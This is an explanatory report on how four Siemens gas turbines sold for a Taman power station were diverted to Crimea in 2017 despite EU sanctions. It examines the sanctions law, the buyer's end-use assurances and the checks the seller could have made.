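# The Siemens gas turbines diverted to Crimea in 2017 and what the case teaches about end-use checks

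## The EU ban on energy equipment for Crimea and the companies in the case

By July 2017 four large gas turbines from a Siemens joint venture in St Petersburg were in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in March 2014. The joint venture had sold them for a power station at Taman in southern Russia, under a contract that ruled out their use in Crimea, and EU law barred European companies from supplying energy equipment for use there. In response, Siemens changed how it delivers turbines to Russia, the EU and US sanctioned the Russian companies involved, and prosecutors in Hamburg took up the case. The case is also relevant to the newer problem of how sellers and governments could check where gas turbines go when the buyer says they will power large groups of AI chips.

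### Why Crimea needed power stations

When Russia annexed Crimea, the peninsula depended on mainland Ukraine for most of its electricity. Of the more than 6.3 billion kilowatt-hours that entered its grid before February 2014, more than 5.0 billion came from the mainland, according to Crimea Is Ukraine's *Energy Sources of the Peninsula*. These are almost certainly yearly figures, which would mean that Crimea drew about 720 megawatts (MW) on average and Ukraine supplied about 570 MW of that. A 2015 commentary in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, put Ukraine's share higher, at up to 90%.

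Russian officials planned two remedies. One was to lay cables under the Kerch Strait, which separates Crimea from southern Russia, with a planned capacity of 800–840 MW by 2017 (The Moscow Times, *Russia to Construct Energy Bridge to Annexed Crimea*, 2015). The other was to build power stations on the peninsula. The option the Russian Energy Ministry chose included at least 700 MW of gas-fired plant at Simferopol and Sevastopol and new transmission lines (Kyiv Post, *Power supply plan for Crimea to cost 71 billion rubles*). The plan had grown by the time the third cable line opened, when Energy Minister Alexander Novak told TASS that the two plants would add 940 MW in 2017–2018 (*Third line of power bridge to Crimea put into operation*). At their formal launch in March 2019, President Vladimir Putin said that they matched what Crimea used to get from Ukraine and could cover 90% of its needs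 (The Moscow Times, 2019).

Novak also planned for Crimea and Taman together. *Energy Ministry seeking unrealized capacity supply agreements for Crimea, Taman* (Interfax, 2014) reports that in November 2014 he spoke of 1.67 gigawatts of new capacity "in Crimea and Taman" at a cost of 50 billion rubles, without giving separate figures for the two. The Russian business daily Vedomosti had already named the builder for Crimea that August: Technopromexport (TPE), a state-owned builder of power stations. Kyiv Post's *Rostec unit to build power plants in Crimea*, which relayed the story, says Putin had settled the matter with the head of TPE's parent group on 13 August. So when TPE sought turbines for Taman in 2015, anyone who read the Russian business press could know that it also had two plants to equip in Crimea.

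### What the EU prohibited

The Council of the European Union built the EU's Crimea sanctions in three steps during 2014. In June, *Council Regulation (EU) No 692/2014* (2014) dealt only with imports from Crimea. On 30 July, *Council Regulation (EU) No 825/2014* (2014) banned the sale of key equipment for transport, telecommunications, energy, and oil, gas and mineral extraction there. In December, *Council Regulation (EU) No 1351/2014* (2014) replaced the July articles with a broader version, which applied when TPE bought the turbines in 2015. It gave companies until 21 March 2015 to finish contracts made before 20 December 2014, so the turbine sale could not have qualified.

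The core of the December text is Article 2b. A seller under EU law may not "sell, supply, transfer, or export" anything on a long list, Annex II, in either of two situations:

- the recipient is a person, company or other body in Crimea, or
- the goods are "for use in" Crimea, whoever buys them.

Annex II lists goods by customs heading. Gas turbines come under heading 8411, generators and generating sets under 8501 and 8502, electrical control panels under 8537 and automatic regulating instruments under 9032. The ban therefore covers a complete turbine set under several headings.

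To apply the first ban, a seller mostly needs to know who the customer is and where it operates. The second, the "for use in" ban, covers a sale to a Moscow company if the machine will end up running in Sevastopol, so the seller has to judge where it will be used. The Council softened the rule accordingly. Under Article 2b(3), the second ban does not apply where there are "no reasonable grounds to determine" that the goods will go to Crimea. The preamble extends the same allowance to legitimate business with companies outside Crimea that also operate inside it, a description that fits TPE.

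The preamble calls for sellers to judge the place of use by "objective elements", such as the destination of the shipment, the postal codes of delivery, any indication of the place of consumption, and what the importer has documented. The list is open-ended, but its examples are all the kind of information found in paperwork, much of which comes from the buyer. The 2014 text did not require sellers to visit the site.

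Two further provisions deal with the seller's state of mind. Article 4, the circumvention clause, prohibits taking part "knowingly and intentionally, including indirectly" in activities whose object or effect is to get round the ban. This matters for sales through middlemen because the December wording of Article 2b(1) dropped the phrase "directly or indirectly", which the July ban on selling goods had included. Article 5, which dates from June and was unchanged by the later amendments, frees people and companies from liability for a breach if they were unaware of it and had "no reasonable cause to suspect" it.

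Article 2b(3) determines whether the "for use in" ban covers a sale, whereas Article 5 excuses someone whose sale was covered. On a plain reading, Article 2b(3) is more generous, since a seller can have cause to suspect something without having grounds to determine it. Both depend on what was reasonable given the facts the seller could have found. A seller who asks nothing will find it hard to show that there was nothing to suspect, but the regulation sets no standard for how much asking is enough.

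The ban covered services as well as equipment. EU companies could not provide technical assistance with listed goods for use in Crimea, and the July definition of that term includes assembly, testing, maintenance and spoken advice. Article 2c also barred them from providing engineering services for Crimean energy infrastructure, regardless of where the equipment came from. A European turbine maker therefore could not lawfully help start one of its turbines in Crimea, however the turbine had got there.

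There was a gap in who had to obey. Article 10 of the Council of the European Union's June regulation binds companies incorporated in a member state, EU citizens anywhere in the world, and any company for business it does at least partly in the EU. Siemens in Munich was plainly within it, as was any German manager working in Russia. A Russian company with a German majority owner was not, unless some part of the deal ran through the EU. The commentary in Policy Options seized on this in 2015. Siemens's chief executive had said that "German Siemens" would not take part in building Crimean power stations, and the commentary called this a large loophole, because the seller was a joint venture on Russian soil and the delivery address was a Russian region next door to Crimea. (In 2025 the European Union added a duty on EU companies to use their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining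 the ban.)

### Why the sale for Taman was lawful

The EU also imposed sanctions on mainland Russia in 2014, but these were much narrower. According to the European Commission's *Information Note to EU business on operating and/or investing in Crimea/Sevastopol* (2018), they restricted access to EU capital markets, trade in arms, exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military applications) to military and certain mixed customers, and technology and services for certain oil projects. They did not cover a gas turbine for an ordinary civilian power station. Taman lies on internationally recognised Russian territory, about 16 km from Crimea, so the Crimean ban did not apply there either, as Reuters explained in a July 2017 report that Fox Business carried as *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*. The same turbines could therefore be supplied legally for use at Taman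 but not in Crimea.

Whether the ban applied therefore depended on the destination, and a seller initially relies on the buyer for that information. An *end-use assurance* is a buyer's promise about where, by whom and for what the goods will be used. An *end-use check* is any step that tests the promise against facts, such as a visit to the site where the power station is supposed to be built. *Due diligence* is the wider set of inquiries that a seller makes into a buyer and a project before and during a sale. It may include end-use checks, but a company can do much of it from the office, by searching ownership records or collecting signed declarations. *Diversion* means moving goods to a place, user or use other than the one the seller was told about.

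Diversion to Crimea was a recognised risk soon after the turbines were ordered. In July 2015 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, warned companies in *Ukraine-related Designations; Sectoral Sanctions Identifications; Cote d'Ivoire Designation Removals* (2015) that traders were omitting or obscuring references to Crimea and Crimean place names in transaction documents. This is a problem for the EU ban, which gives shipping destinations and postal codes as examples of evidence. The European Commission later told companies to pay particular attention to the location of end use and to judge each case separately. It did this in January 2018, half a year after the turbines had gone, in a note that it said was not guidance.

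### The turbine

The turbines diverted to Crimea were SGT5-2000Es, heavy-duty gas turbines for 50-hertz grids such as those of Russia and Ukraine. The SGT5-2000E works like a jet engine. A 16-stage compressor squeezes incoming air, burners heat it in two combustion chambers large enough for a technician to walk into, and the hot gas expands through a four-stage turbine that turns both the compressor and a generator. Siemens Energy's current product page, *SGT5-2000E*, gives the output of one unit as 198 MW. An older Siemens brochure, *Gas turbine SGT-800*, lists 187 MW, which is probably closer to what a buyer could expect in 2015.

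A combined-cycle plant uses the gas turbine's 536°C exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine. Siemens Energy's *Gas turbines at combined-cycle power plants* gives an output of 290 MW for a plant with one SGT5-2000E and 581 MW for a plant with two. The steam side adds roughly 90 MW per gas turbine without burning more gas, and raises efficiency from 37.6% to over 55%. Interfax (2018) reported that each of the Crimean stations has two 235 MW units. That is more than an SGT5-2000E can produce alone but less than the standard 290 MW for a combined-cycle plant, so the design evidently included steam turbines. The two stations have four units in total, the same as the number of gas turbines bought for Taman.

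A customer buys the core engine, which is 10.3 metres long and weighs about 189 tonnes, as part of a package. The package also includes the generator, the instrumentation and control system, and auxiliaries such as the air intake, exhaust, fuel and lubricating-oil systems, and electrical equipment. Someone then has to connect all this on site and commission it, which means testing and tuning the installed turbine to bring it into service. A buyer who has the engine but cannot call on the maker therefore needs another source of controls and expertise to generate electricity.

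Few companies could have supplied the machine. The world total for this type is about 500, all from Siemens or its licensees. Siemens Energy counts roughly 300 that it has sold and more than 200 under licence. One of Fox Business' anonymous sources said that only Siemens and its subsidiaries made the type, which leaves out the licensees. TPE could not easily have switched to another model, because engineers design a power station around a specific turbine and only a handful of manufacturers build gas turbines of this size. General Electric and Mitsubishi are the largest besides Siemens.

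### The companies

Siemens, the German engineering group, sold the turbines through Siemens Gas Turbine Technologies (SGTT), a joint venture that made them at its factory in St Petersburg. Siemens owned 65% of SGTT, and the Russian equipment maker Power Machines owned the other 35%. TASS describes Power Machines as the company of Alexei Mordashov, a Russian industrialist. Because the turbines were made in Russia, they never crossed an EU border on their way to the customer, and EU customs officers had no occasion to check their destination.

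The buyer, TPE, is a subsidiary of Rostec, the Russian state technology group, as The Moscow Times noted in *Russia to Buy Gas Turbines for Crimea From Siemens Subsidiary* (2015). Rostec (2019) later credited TPE with building both Crimean plants. But two legal entities were named Technopromexport. The sanctions listing of August 2017, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1417* (2017), distinguishes them. OAO TPE, a joint-stock company, had been on the Russian register since 1992. OOO TPE, a limited liability company, was registered on 8 May 2014, less than two months after the annexation. They shared an address on Novy Arbat street in Moscow and a director general, Sergey Topor-Gilka.

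OAO TPE signed for the turbines and gave the end-use assurance. It then passed the turbines to OOO TPE, which broke the assurance by moving them to Crimea. Global Energy Monitor's *Tavri power station* describes the transfer as a resale from one Rostec subsidiary to another, which was building the Crimean plants. The two companies were separate on paper but closely linked. The Council of the European Union recorded that Topor-Gilka led the negotiations with SGTT as head of OOO TPE, which was not the contracting party. OAO TPE had also operated in Crimea itself, and the United States had sanctioned it for this in December 2015, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Additional Individuals and Entities in Connection with the Conflict* (2018).

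The last company is Interautomatika, a Moscow firm that specialises in control systems for power stations. Siemens owned 45.7% of it, as well as a majority of the company that made the turbines. According to the Council of the European Union's listing, Interautomatika had contracts for building the Sevastopol and Simferopol plants and installing gas turbines there. The listing gives no dates for those contracts, so it doesn't show whether Siemens could have learned of the diversion from them in time.

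## The order and the shipments, spring 2015 to early 2016

OAO TPE ordered the turbines from SGTT on 10 March 2015. A Siemens employee told the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that between October 2014 and February 2015 the company's management had asked the German government whether turbines for Taman would be a problem. The government had no objection, as long as the equipment did not end up in Crimea. This account appears in *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious*, a detailed chronology by the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press. The chronology presents Siemens as probably complicit, but it keeps commentary separate from the evidence, much of which comes from Russian procurement records.

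TPE's plans for Crimea were also public. On 13 February 2015, less than a month before the order, the director of OAO TPE's Sevastopol branch told a hearing that each of the two Crimean plants would have two 235 MW combined-cycle units, as the Russian Energy Ministry had suggested. One SGT5-2000E in its Russian version and a steam turbine together produce 235 MW. So when OAO TPE ordered these turbines for Taman, it was already planning four units of that size in Crimea.

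### The Vedomosti report and Siemens's replies

On 30 June 2015 Vedomosti reported that the turbines were really for Crimea, citing a government official and someone close to one of the parties. Meduza's *Siemens to bypass sanctions and work in Crimea* (2015) summarised the story: TPE had signed in the spring and made a down payment, and the contract named the Krasnodar region as the destination. But one source called the delivery to Taman "simply a formality" to get round the sanctions. The Moscow Times reported that the turbines would then go on to Crimea. According to Euromaidan Press' *Siemens set to violate sanctions regime, helping build power stations in Crimea* (2015), Vedomosti's sources also said that TPE could maintain the turbines by buying spare parts from Siemens in China or Iran and finding technicians in Russia.

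Siemens declined to comment to Vedomosti. On the same day a spokeswoman told The Moscow Times that the company would abide by the sanctions and could not discuss individual contracts. Within two days Siemens said on its website that it had signed no contract with TPE to supply equipment to Crimea. It added that it had "no reason to believe" the turbines were destined for the peninsula. Euromaidan Press' *Siemens to help provide forbidden power to Crimea* reports that a spokesperson repeated this to the Frankfurter Rundschau, a German newspaper, and that TPE also insisted the turbines were for the Krasnodar region.

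The statement about the contract did not contradict Vedomosti, which had itself reported that the contract named Krasnodar. The claim to have "no reason to believe" matters more because it is close to the EU's test for excusing a breach, "no reasonable cause to suspect". The report was a red flag, meaning a fact that should make a seller doubt an end-use assurance, even though anonymous sources can be wrong and Siemens had the buyer's written promise. Siemens could also judge the report better than other readers could. It knew when SGTT had signed and what destination the contract named, so it could see that Vedomosti's sources knew the terms of an unpublished deal.

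### TPE's tenders for Taman and Crimea

Construction of the Crimean plants began on 1 August 2015, according to the peninsula's de facto energy minister. On 21 August, OOO TPE, the newer of the two companies, invited bids for four steam turbines with generators, at a maximum price of nearly 4.2 billion rubles (about €56 million). The documents specified 235 MW units, each built around a 165 MW gas turbine, and gave Taman as the place of delivery.

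In this tender, OOO TPE was buying four steam turbines to match the four gas turbines that OAO TPE had bought for Taman. A week later, a notice board at the Sevastopol building site named OOO TPE as the developer there. Power Machines, SGTT's minority owner, won the tender, so it knew what the customer was ordering. The paperwork may also have been inconsistent. UNIAN's *Germany's Siemens produces turbines for annexed Crimea bypassing sanctions* relays a report that TPE's procurement plan assigned the 4.2 billion rubles to equipment for Simferopol and Sevastopol, although Euromaidan Press lists the purchase under Taman.

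The next tenders showed the overlap between the Taman and Crimean projects more clearly. On 29 January 2016 OOO TPE advertised for control systems for the Sevastopol and Simferopol plants, each with two 235 MW units. It cancelled both tenders on 2 March and reissued them on 31 March for two stations called "Taman1" and "Taman2". Euromaidan Press compared the documents and found them almost identical apart from the station names and, for one pair, the climate data. The "Taman1" documents still had the contract number and date for the Sevastopol plant.

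A record dated 9 February 2016 lists Interautomatika, a controls firm part-owned by Siemens, among the bidders for the January tenders. People at Interautomatika therefore knew by then that OOO TPE was equipping Crimean plants for gas turbines of this class. They may not have told Siemens, which had representatives on the firm's supervisory board, but a minority shareholder does not normally see every bid.

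### What the contract provided

The contract between SGTT and OAO TPE is not public. Its terms have come out through court papers and statements by the two sides, which had opposite interests in how they looked.

The contract's parties and date are well established because the Moscow Arbitration Court's decision of December 2017 gives both, as summarised in Euromaidan Press's *Siemens fails to convince Russian court that it was duped*. The price comes from Siemens's legal claim, which the Russian edition of Forbes saw. The total was close to €213 million, and each turbine cost €27.95 million, with extra charges for items such as stronger earthquake protection. The contract covered seven turbines, of which SGTT delivered four. At that price, seven turbines cost about €196 million, which would leave about €17 million for extras.

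The most important term was the final-destination clause, which fixed where TPE could install the turbines and ruled out Crimea. According to UNIAN's *Moscow court rejects Siemens claim on return of Crimea turbines*, three provisions confined installation to the Krasnodar region. TPE asked the court to strike them out, so both sides accept that they existed. Accounts differ on how precisely the contract defined the site. UNIAN's *Turbines Siemens supplied to Russia could re-emerge in occupied Crimea* reports that Nikolai Rotmistrov, a Siemens manager in Russia, said the contract named Taman. Another Siemens official spoke of a particular village in the region, Rayevskaya. The difference matters in practice because an inspector needs a specific place to visit.

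TPE also promised not to use the turbines to supply Crimea from outside. In one version, it guaranteed that they would not run at any power station connected to the Crimean grid. In another, reported by Vedomosti in 2016, the promise covered only stations that were directly connected to Crimea or whose sole purpose was to supply it. The wider promise would have been hard for even an honest buyer to keep, because Energy Minister Novak had said in December 2014 that the Taman station was meant to make Crimea's power supply more reliable, and cables under the Kerch Strait would soon connect the Crimean and Russian grids.

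Siemens's own statements are the only source on what remedies it had. Dietrich Möller, the head of Siemens in Russia, told Vedomosti in April 2016 that the company had "checked everything" and could cancel the contract if Rostec tried to move the turbines. He added that machines of this size were visible from space. But cancellation is a weak threat once the buyer has the turbines, and spotting a moved turbine does not recover it. None of the published accounts mentions a right to inspect the turbines or a fixed penalty for moving them.

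It was also unclear whether the restrictions would be enforceable in Russia. Nikolai Zaichenko, a corporate lawyer, told the Frankfurter Rundschau in 2015 that under Russian property law a supplier cannot forbid a buyer to resell goods or send them to another region. According to TASS, TPE's lawyers later made a similar argument in court, saying that Russian law applied because both parties were Russian companies.

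On 16 October 2015 OAO TPE agreed to sell the four turbines to OOO TPE for €129.18 million, €17.4 million more than it was paying SGTT. According to Siemens, the resale contract left out the restrictions. OAO TPE's bankruptcy papers give the price as €152.4 million, which is the same price plus Russia's 18% value-added tax. TASS dates the resale to October 2016, but OAO TPE sent its first invoice on 21 December 2015, so the earlier date must be right.

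### What crossed the EU border

The joint venture probably did not build the turbines in St Petersburg, although that is the usual account and the one used in the description of SGTT above. The German broadcaster DW reported that it did, and Russia's industry minister, Denis Manturov, said that the turbines for the Crimean plants were made in Russia with foreign components, according to TASS.

Hamburg prosecutors, who charged five people over the exports in 2024, say the turbines went by sea from Hamburg to St Petersburg between November 2015 and January 2016 (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024). In November 2017, TPE's lawyer told reporters that Siemens had just admitted in a letter that the turbines came from Germany and that Siemens AG, the parent company, had sent them to Russia. TPE had assumed that SGTT made them, because clause 4.1 of the contract required it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Crimean turbines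 manufactured in Germany, not Russia, as previously believed*, 2017). TPE had an interest in embarrassing Siemens, but the prosecutors also say the turbines were shipped from Germany.

Siemens almost certainly shipped four gas turbines from Hamburg rather than components for assembly in Russia, although SGTT may have done some finishing work. Ukrinform's *Germany charges five over Crimea sanctions breach* puts the value of the Hamburg exports at €111 million, and four turbines at the contract price come to €111.8 million. Components alone should have been worth less. SGTT's new factory also opened only on 18 June 2015, which would have left it about six months to build four large turbines before OAO TPE began invoicing for the equipment.

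After that the turbines seem to have stayed in St Petersburg. OOO TPE's purchasing records include a contract for storing gas turbines there from December 2015 to June 2016. According to DW's *Siemens sells Russia firm over turbine scandal* (2017), Siemens gave a later delivery date of summer 2016. The two dates are compatible if Siemens meant the formal handover. OAO TPE's last invoices to OOO TPE, dated 14 July 2016, also suggest a transfer in stages.

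The place of manufacture matters because the EU ban did not bind a Russian company such as SGTT unless part of the deal ran through the EU. UNIAN relayed a theory that Moscow had chosen the joint venture for this reason. If SGTT had built the turbines in Russia, German prosecutors would have had to base their case on decisions made in Germany or on the actions of individual EU citizens. An export from Hamburg is much simpler to prosecute, because a German company shipped the goods from a German port.

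The export also changes the date at which to judge what Siemens knew. The Vedomosti report came after the sale in March 2015, so it counts against Siemens only if the exports are relevant acts too. In that case, everything else Siemens learned up to January 2016 also counts. According to the Duane Morris law firm note *Germany* (2024), the accused are alleged to have known that the turbines were going to Crimea. German customs officers had an opportunity to examine the shipments, but the papers would presumably have shown a lawful export to St Petersburg.

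### Why four turbines were too many for Taman

Four units of 235 MW make 940 MW. The table compares this with the plans for the two locations.

| Plan or order | Capacity | 235 MW units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sevastopol and Simferopol, February 2015 | 940 MW | 4 |
| Taman, December 2014 | 660 MW | 2.8 |
| Taman, January 2016 | 450 MW | 1.9 |
| Four turbines delivered | 940 MW | 4 |
| Seven turbines ordered | 1,645 MW | 7 |

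The four turbines matched the Crimean plants exactly. At Taman they would have exceeded the original plan by 280 MW, more than the capacity of one unit. In late January 2016 Novak cut the Taman plan to 450 MW, enough for two units. By then the shipments from Hamburg were finished or nearly finished, so the cut could hardly have prevented them.

TPE's August tender ruled out an innocent explanation for the 660 MW figure, because it added a steam turbine to each unit, also for delivery to Taman. In March 2015, SGTT's staff might still have thought that four gas turbines suited the site. SGTT was selling only the gas turbines, and at the tender's rating of 165 MW each, four produce exactly 660 MW without steam turbines.

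The original order for seven is harder to explain. With steam turbines, seven units would have produced 1,645 MW, about two and a half times what the ministry planned for Taman. Even without steam turbines, they would have produced 1,155 MW, at 165 MW each. The 1,645 MW total is much closer to the 1,540 MW that Novak planned in December 2014 for Crimea and Taman together (880 MW for the two Crimean plants and 660 MW for Taman). That may be a coincidence, and some of the seven may have been options that TPE never took up. But SGTT knew, without relying on press reports, how many turbines it had agreed to supply.

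Euromaidan Press goes further and argues that TPE could not have planned for 940 MW in February 2015 without already having an arrangement with Siemens. But engineers can design a plant around a well-known turbine before anyone has agreed to sell them one. TPE could also have had another supplier in mind, since the Iranian company Mapna built turbines under a Siemens licence. The capacity figures gave Siemens good reason to ask where the turbines would go, but they don't prove that it already knew.

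### What the seller could have checked before shipping

A pre-shipment check is an end-use check made before the goods leave the seller's control. For Siemens, the last safe time for one was January 2016, when the final turbines left Hamburg, although SGTT may have kept some control in St Petersburg until the summer. Siemens is known to have taken three steps. It consulted the German government, wrote restrictions into the contract and, according to a company official, obtained written confirmation from the customer just before shipment. The confirmation was another end-use assurance from the same buyer. Möller said Siemens had "checked everything" and may have meant more than these steps, but he did not say what.

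Siemens could have started by asking TPE who was paying for the Taman station. By January 2016 the government had neither chosen an investor nor held a tender. Its August 2014 decree on new power stations gave costs for the Crimean plants but none for Taman. TPE later told Vedomosti that Rostec had proposed it as the builder before any tender, and that it had ordered the turbines on this basis. Siemens could have asked to see that appointment in writing. Möller answered that developers commonly order the main equipment first and hold the tender afterwards. That may be true, but TPE still had a contract worth over €200 million for a project it had no right to build, and the tender failed when the government held it in June 2016.

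Asking for building permits would probably have produced little or nothing. A permit requires a site and a design, and even in March 2016 TPE's documents gave no address for "Taman1" or "Taman2". The Sevastopol plant had an address, a named developer and a completion date of 1 March 2018.

The easiest thing to look up was whether the Taman plant was due to be connected to the grid. On 9 September 2015 the Energy Ministry approved its plan for the Russian power system up to 2021. Euromaidan Press found two Crimean plants of 470 MW each in the plan, but no power station at Taman. Novak was still talking about a Taman plant in January 2016, so the government had not dropped the idea. But a large power station takes years to plan and connect, and this one was missing from the plan six months after TPE had ordered its turbines.

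Siemens could also have checked the buyer again while the shipments were under way. The US sanctioned OAO TPE on 22 December 2015. The sanctions did not make the EU export illegal, but they were an official finding about the company whose promise Siemens was relying on. The resale to OOO TPE would have been harder to discover because the contract was not in the public procurement register. Siemens would have had to ask OAO TPE directly whether it still meant to own and use the turbines.

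A visit to Taman would almost certainly have found no construction, since Euromaidan Press reports that there was none even in November 2016. An empty site would have been consistent with both Möller's explanation and Vedomosti's, so it would not have shown which was right. The visit would have been useful only if Siemens had a rule about what to do next, such as shipping nothing until TPE had laid foundations for the turbines. Such a rule would have kept all four turbines in Germany in January 2016, but it would probably have led to a dispute with TPE over late delivery.

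## Four delivered turbines and no power station, mid-2016 to June 2017

By the summer of 2016 all four turbines were in Russia, but the power station at Taman still had no builder. The Russian government had invited bids in February for a plant of at most 450 MW, plus a margin of 10%, but nobody had bid by the deadline of 1 July.

Lyrchikova, a Reuters reporter, asked people in the industry why. Some blamed the financial terms and the two-and-a-half-year timetable, with fines for long overruns. Others feared that a plant able to send electricity to Crimea would get them into trouble under EU sanctions, and one source said Western suppliers had warned several potential bidders about this. Siemens had already sold turbines for the same plant.

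TPE had been on the list of interested companies but did not bid either. OAO TPE, the entity that had bought the turbines, later said it was ineligible because insolvency proceedings against it had begun.

The Taman project could still have been genuine after the tender failed. Lyrchikova's sources said the government was considering giving TPE the job without a competition, and the head of TPE's unit in Simferopol told her he saw no reason why not. But even if TPE had got the contract, a 450 MW plant would have needed only two of the four turbines.

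### The handover in August 2016

Siemens at first told journalists that it had delivered the turbines in June 2016. It then changed the date to August, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Correction to Siemens Equipment Article* (2017). The later date matters because it puts the delivery after the failed tender.

Joe Kaeser, Siemens's chief executive, also dated the handover to August when he defended the company in Der Spiegel in September 2017. Euromaidan Press' *Siemens CEO's cheap excuses for Crimea sanctions breach VS the facts* quotes the interview at length. Kaeser said that Siemens had investigated the rumours about Crimea "very carefully" up to the handover and found no evidence for them. He said that signs of a new destination appeared only afterwards, when Siemens "no longer had physical control" of the turbines. This implies that Siemens or its joint venture SGTT had control until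 August, so in July they could still have refused to hand over the turbines to an insolvent customer whose plant had no builder.

Siemens gave DW a similar account (Bushuev, 2017, *Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair*). The company said it recognised the first reliable signs of a breach in September 2016, and that it stopped all deliveries when it saw that construction at Taman was on hold. But construction had never started, and Reuters had reported in July that the tender had failed. Siemens either missed that news or did not think it important enough to delay the handover.

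If SGTT had refused to deliver the turbines, TPE would probably have accused it of breaking the contract, as TPE did a few months later over a smaller quantity of equipment. But Siemens maintained that it had a right to cancel, and July was the last month in which cancelling would have stopped TPE from getting the turbines.

### The Reuters report and TPE's written confirmations

On 5 August 2016 Reuters reported that the builders of the two Crimean plants had decided to use Siemens turbines (Zverev and Stolyarov, 2016, *Crimea power project finalizes plan to use turbines from Siemens*). The report relied on three anonymous people, one each from the project, a company working with TPE and a company that had bid for the construction work. All three knew the technical details and said the plants were compatible only with Siemens turbines. One thought the turbines could arrive within two months.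 The reporters added that nobody had suggested Siemens knew of the plan or condoned it.

This was better evidence than the 2015 Vedomosti report, which had relied mainly on what people said about the contract's purpose. The new sources made a technical claim that Siemens's engineers were well placed to judge. But the engineers would have needed the plant designs, and TPE had removed the turbine details from the public tender documents.

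Siemens replied that its turbines were only for the Taman project. A spokesman said the customer "has confirmed several times upon our request" that it would observe the final-destination clause. Kaeser later said the customer had confirmed this in writing, the last time immediately before delivery.

The confirmations added very little to the original promise, because they came from the same company. Any confirmation OAO TPE gave that summer covered turbines it had already agreed to sell to OOO TPE. Siemens could have asked OAO TPE to show that it still owned the turbines, or asked OOO TPE to make the same promise in its own name. An honest buyer could have met either request in a few days.

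No public authority stepped in. The European Commission told Reuters that enforcing the sanctions was up to the member states, and Germany's Economy Ministry had no immediate comment. Three legal experts said there was no precedent on whether a seller was liable if a third party took its goods to Crimea, but they advised companies to be cautious.

### The sale offer and the insolvency

On 16 September 2016, OAO TPE announced that it would auction the four turbines at a starting price of €166.7 million. That is about €41.7 million each, compared with the €27.95 million it had paid SGTT, although the lot may have included generators and other equipment. Nobody bid. TPE told Vedomosti that US sanctions had damaged its finances and that it could no longer take part in the Taman project.

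OAO TPE was offering turbines that it had already sold to its sister company. Euromaidan Press suspects the auction was meant to make it look as if OAO TPE still owned them. Sources for Kommersant, a Russian business daily, thought the aim was to find a new owner who could take the turbines to Crimea without putting Siemens in breach. A lawyer quoted by Vedomosti said a buyer could move the turbines and face sanctions itself, while Rostec would be safe from claims.

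Siemens now had a public notice that its customer did not intend to build at Taman. Euromaidan Press's informants say the contract also banned resale. If they are right, the customer was announcing a breach, which would help explain why Siemens dates its first "reliable signs" to that month.

The insolvency had been visible for longer. OAO TPE's proceedings began between December 2015 and February 2016, depending on the account, and an interim manager, Yuriy Kalakutin, took up his post in March 2016. From then on the final-destination clause gave Siemens less protection, because Siemens would have had trouble collecting damages from an insolvent company. But Siemens could now ask Kalakutin, who was outside TPE's management, about the turbines. He later objected that OAO TPE had made nine of its twelve deliveries to OOO TPE without his consent, and asked for them to be invalidated. By Euromaidan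 Press's reading of the invoices, those nine included one of the four turbines.

A document of 17 February 2017 in the bankruptcy papers records Kalakutin's objection and gives the contract number and price of the resale. If the document was public from that date, as seems likely, anyone following the case could have learned that the turbines belonged to the builder of the Crimean plants. The turbines left for Crimea more than four months later.

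At least one outsider had warned about the insolvency before that. In December 2016, *Germany's Siemens Company accused of scam to bypass Crimean sanctions* (Coynash, 2016) summarised an article in which the Ukrainian journalist Ihor Maskalevych argued that whoever bought the turbines from the insolvent company could refuse to honour its agreement with Siemens. Maskalevych expected a bankruptcy sale and did not know that the turbines had already been resold.

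### Putin's assurance to Sigmar Gabriel

The German weekly WirtschaftsWoche reported that in September 2016 President Putin promised Sigmar Gabriel, then Germany's economy minister, that the turbines would not end up in Crimea. Putin's spokesman declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Crimean scandal prompts Siemens to retreat from Russian energy* (2017). But a German foreign ministry spokesman confirmed to the newspaper Bild am Sonntag that Putin had given such an assurance "at the time of delivery", according to VOA.

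The German government was less forthcoming in parliament. In its formal reply to questions from Green MPs, *Turbinenlieferung auf die von Russland völkerrechtswidrig annektierte Halbinsel Krim* (Bundesregierung, 2017), it said that it could not give details of confidential talks, and that it was neither necessary nor usual to warn a company that moving goods to Crimea would be illegal. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's account, in which Berlin had repeatedly raised impending breaches of the sanctions with Moscow. Gabriel is unlikely to have discussed four gas turbines with Putin unless someone in Berlin thought they might go to Crimea.

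WirtschaftsWoche also reported that the government told Siemens about the promise. If so, the company had some reason to feel reassured, since Putin had the power to stop Rostec. But he had also promised Crimea a stable electricity supply, and nobody outside Russia could hold him to what he had told Gabriel. The German side could have asked for something it could verify, such as regular access to the turbines for embassy staff, but there is no sign that it did.

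### The equipment that Siemens held back

Some of the best evidence in Siemens's favour comes from TPE. On 10 November 2016 TPE announced that police in St Petersburg were looking into SGTT for blocking the shipment of turbine equipment that TPE had fully paid for. TPE's lawyers called the blocking fraud and abuse of authority, and TPE warned that Siemens could be banned from the Russian market. Energy Voice reported the complaint that Siemens was "impeding" shipment. TPE made the complaint eight months before the scandal, so Siemens did not invent the story of the withheld parts to defend itself.

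The complaint was also a red flag. Nothing was being built at Taman, so TPE had no obvious reason to need parts urgently, whereas OOO TPE had two half-built plants in Crimea that needed them. In late December Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, said that late equipment had delayed the Crimean plants from the end of 2017 to mid-2018. He did not say which equipment, but Siemens's refusal probably contributed.

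Siemens had relied on this kind of leverage from the start. In July 2015 it told the German government that its own technicians would commission the turbines, which would in practice ensure their installation in the Krasnodar region, according to the Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2015), a record of written answers to members of parliament. The reasoning was partly sound, because a buyer who needs the maker's staff and parts to start a turbine gains little by hiding it from the maker.

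Siemens weakened its position by delivering the turbines first and keeping the auxiliary equipment. Russia could not make the turbines, but Russian companies might be able to replace the auxiliary equipment. Siemens said that having the turbines without this equipment was like having only the motor of a car, but the motor was the part that was hard for TPE to get. Holding back even one of the four turbines would have put more pressure on TPE than holding back the auxiliary equipment for all of them.

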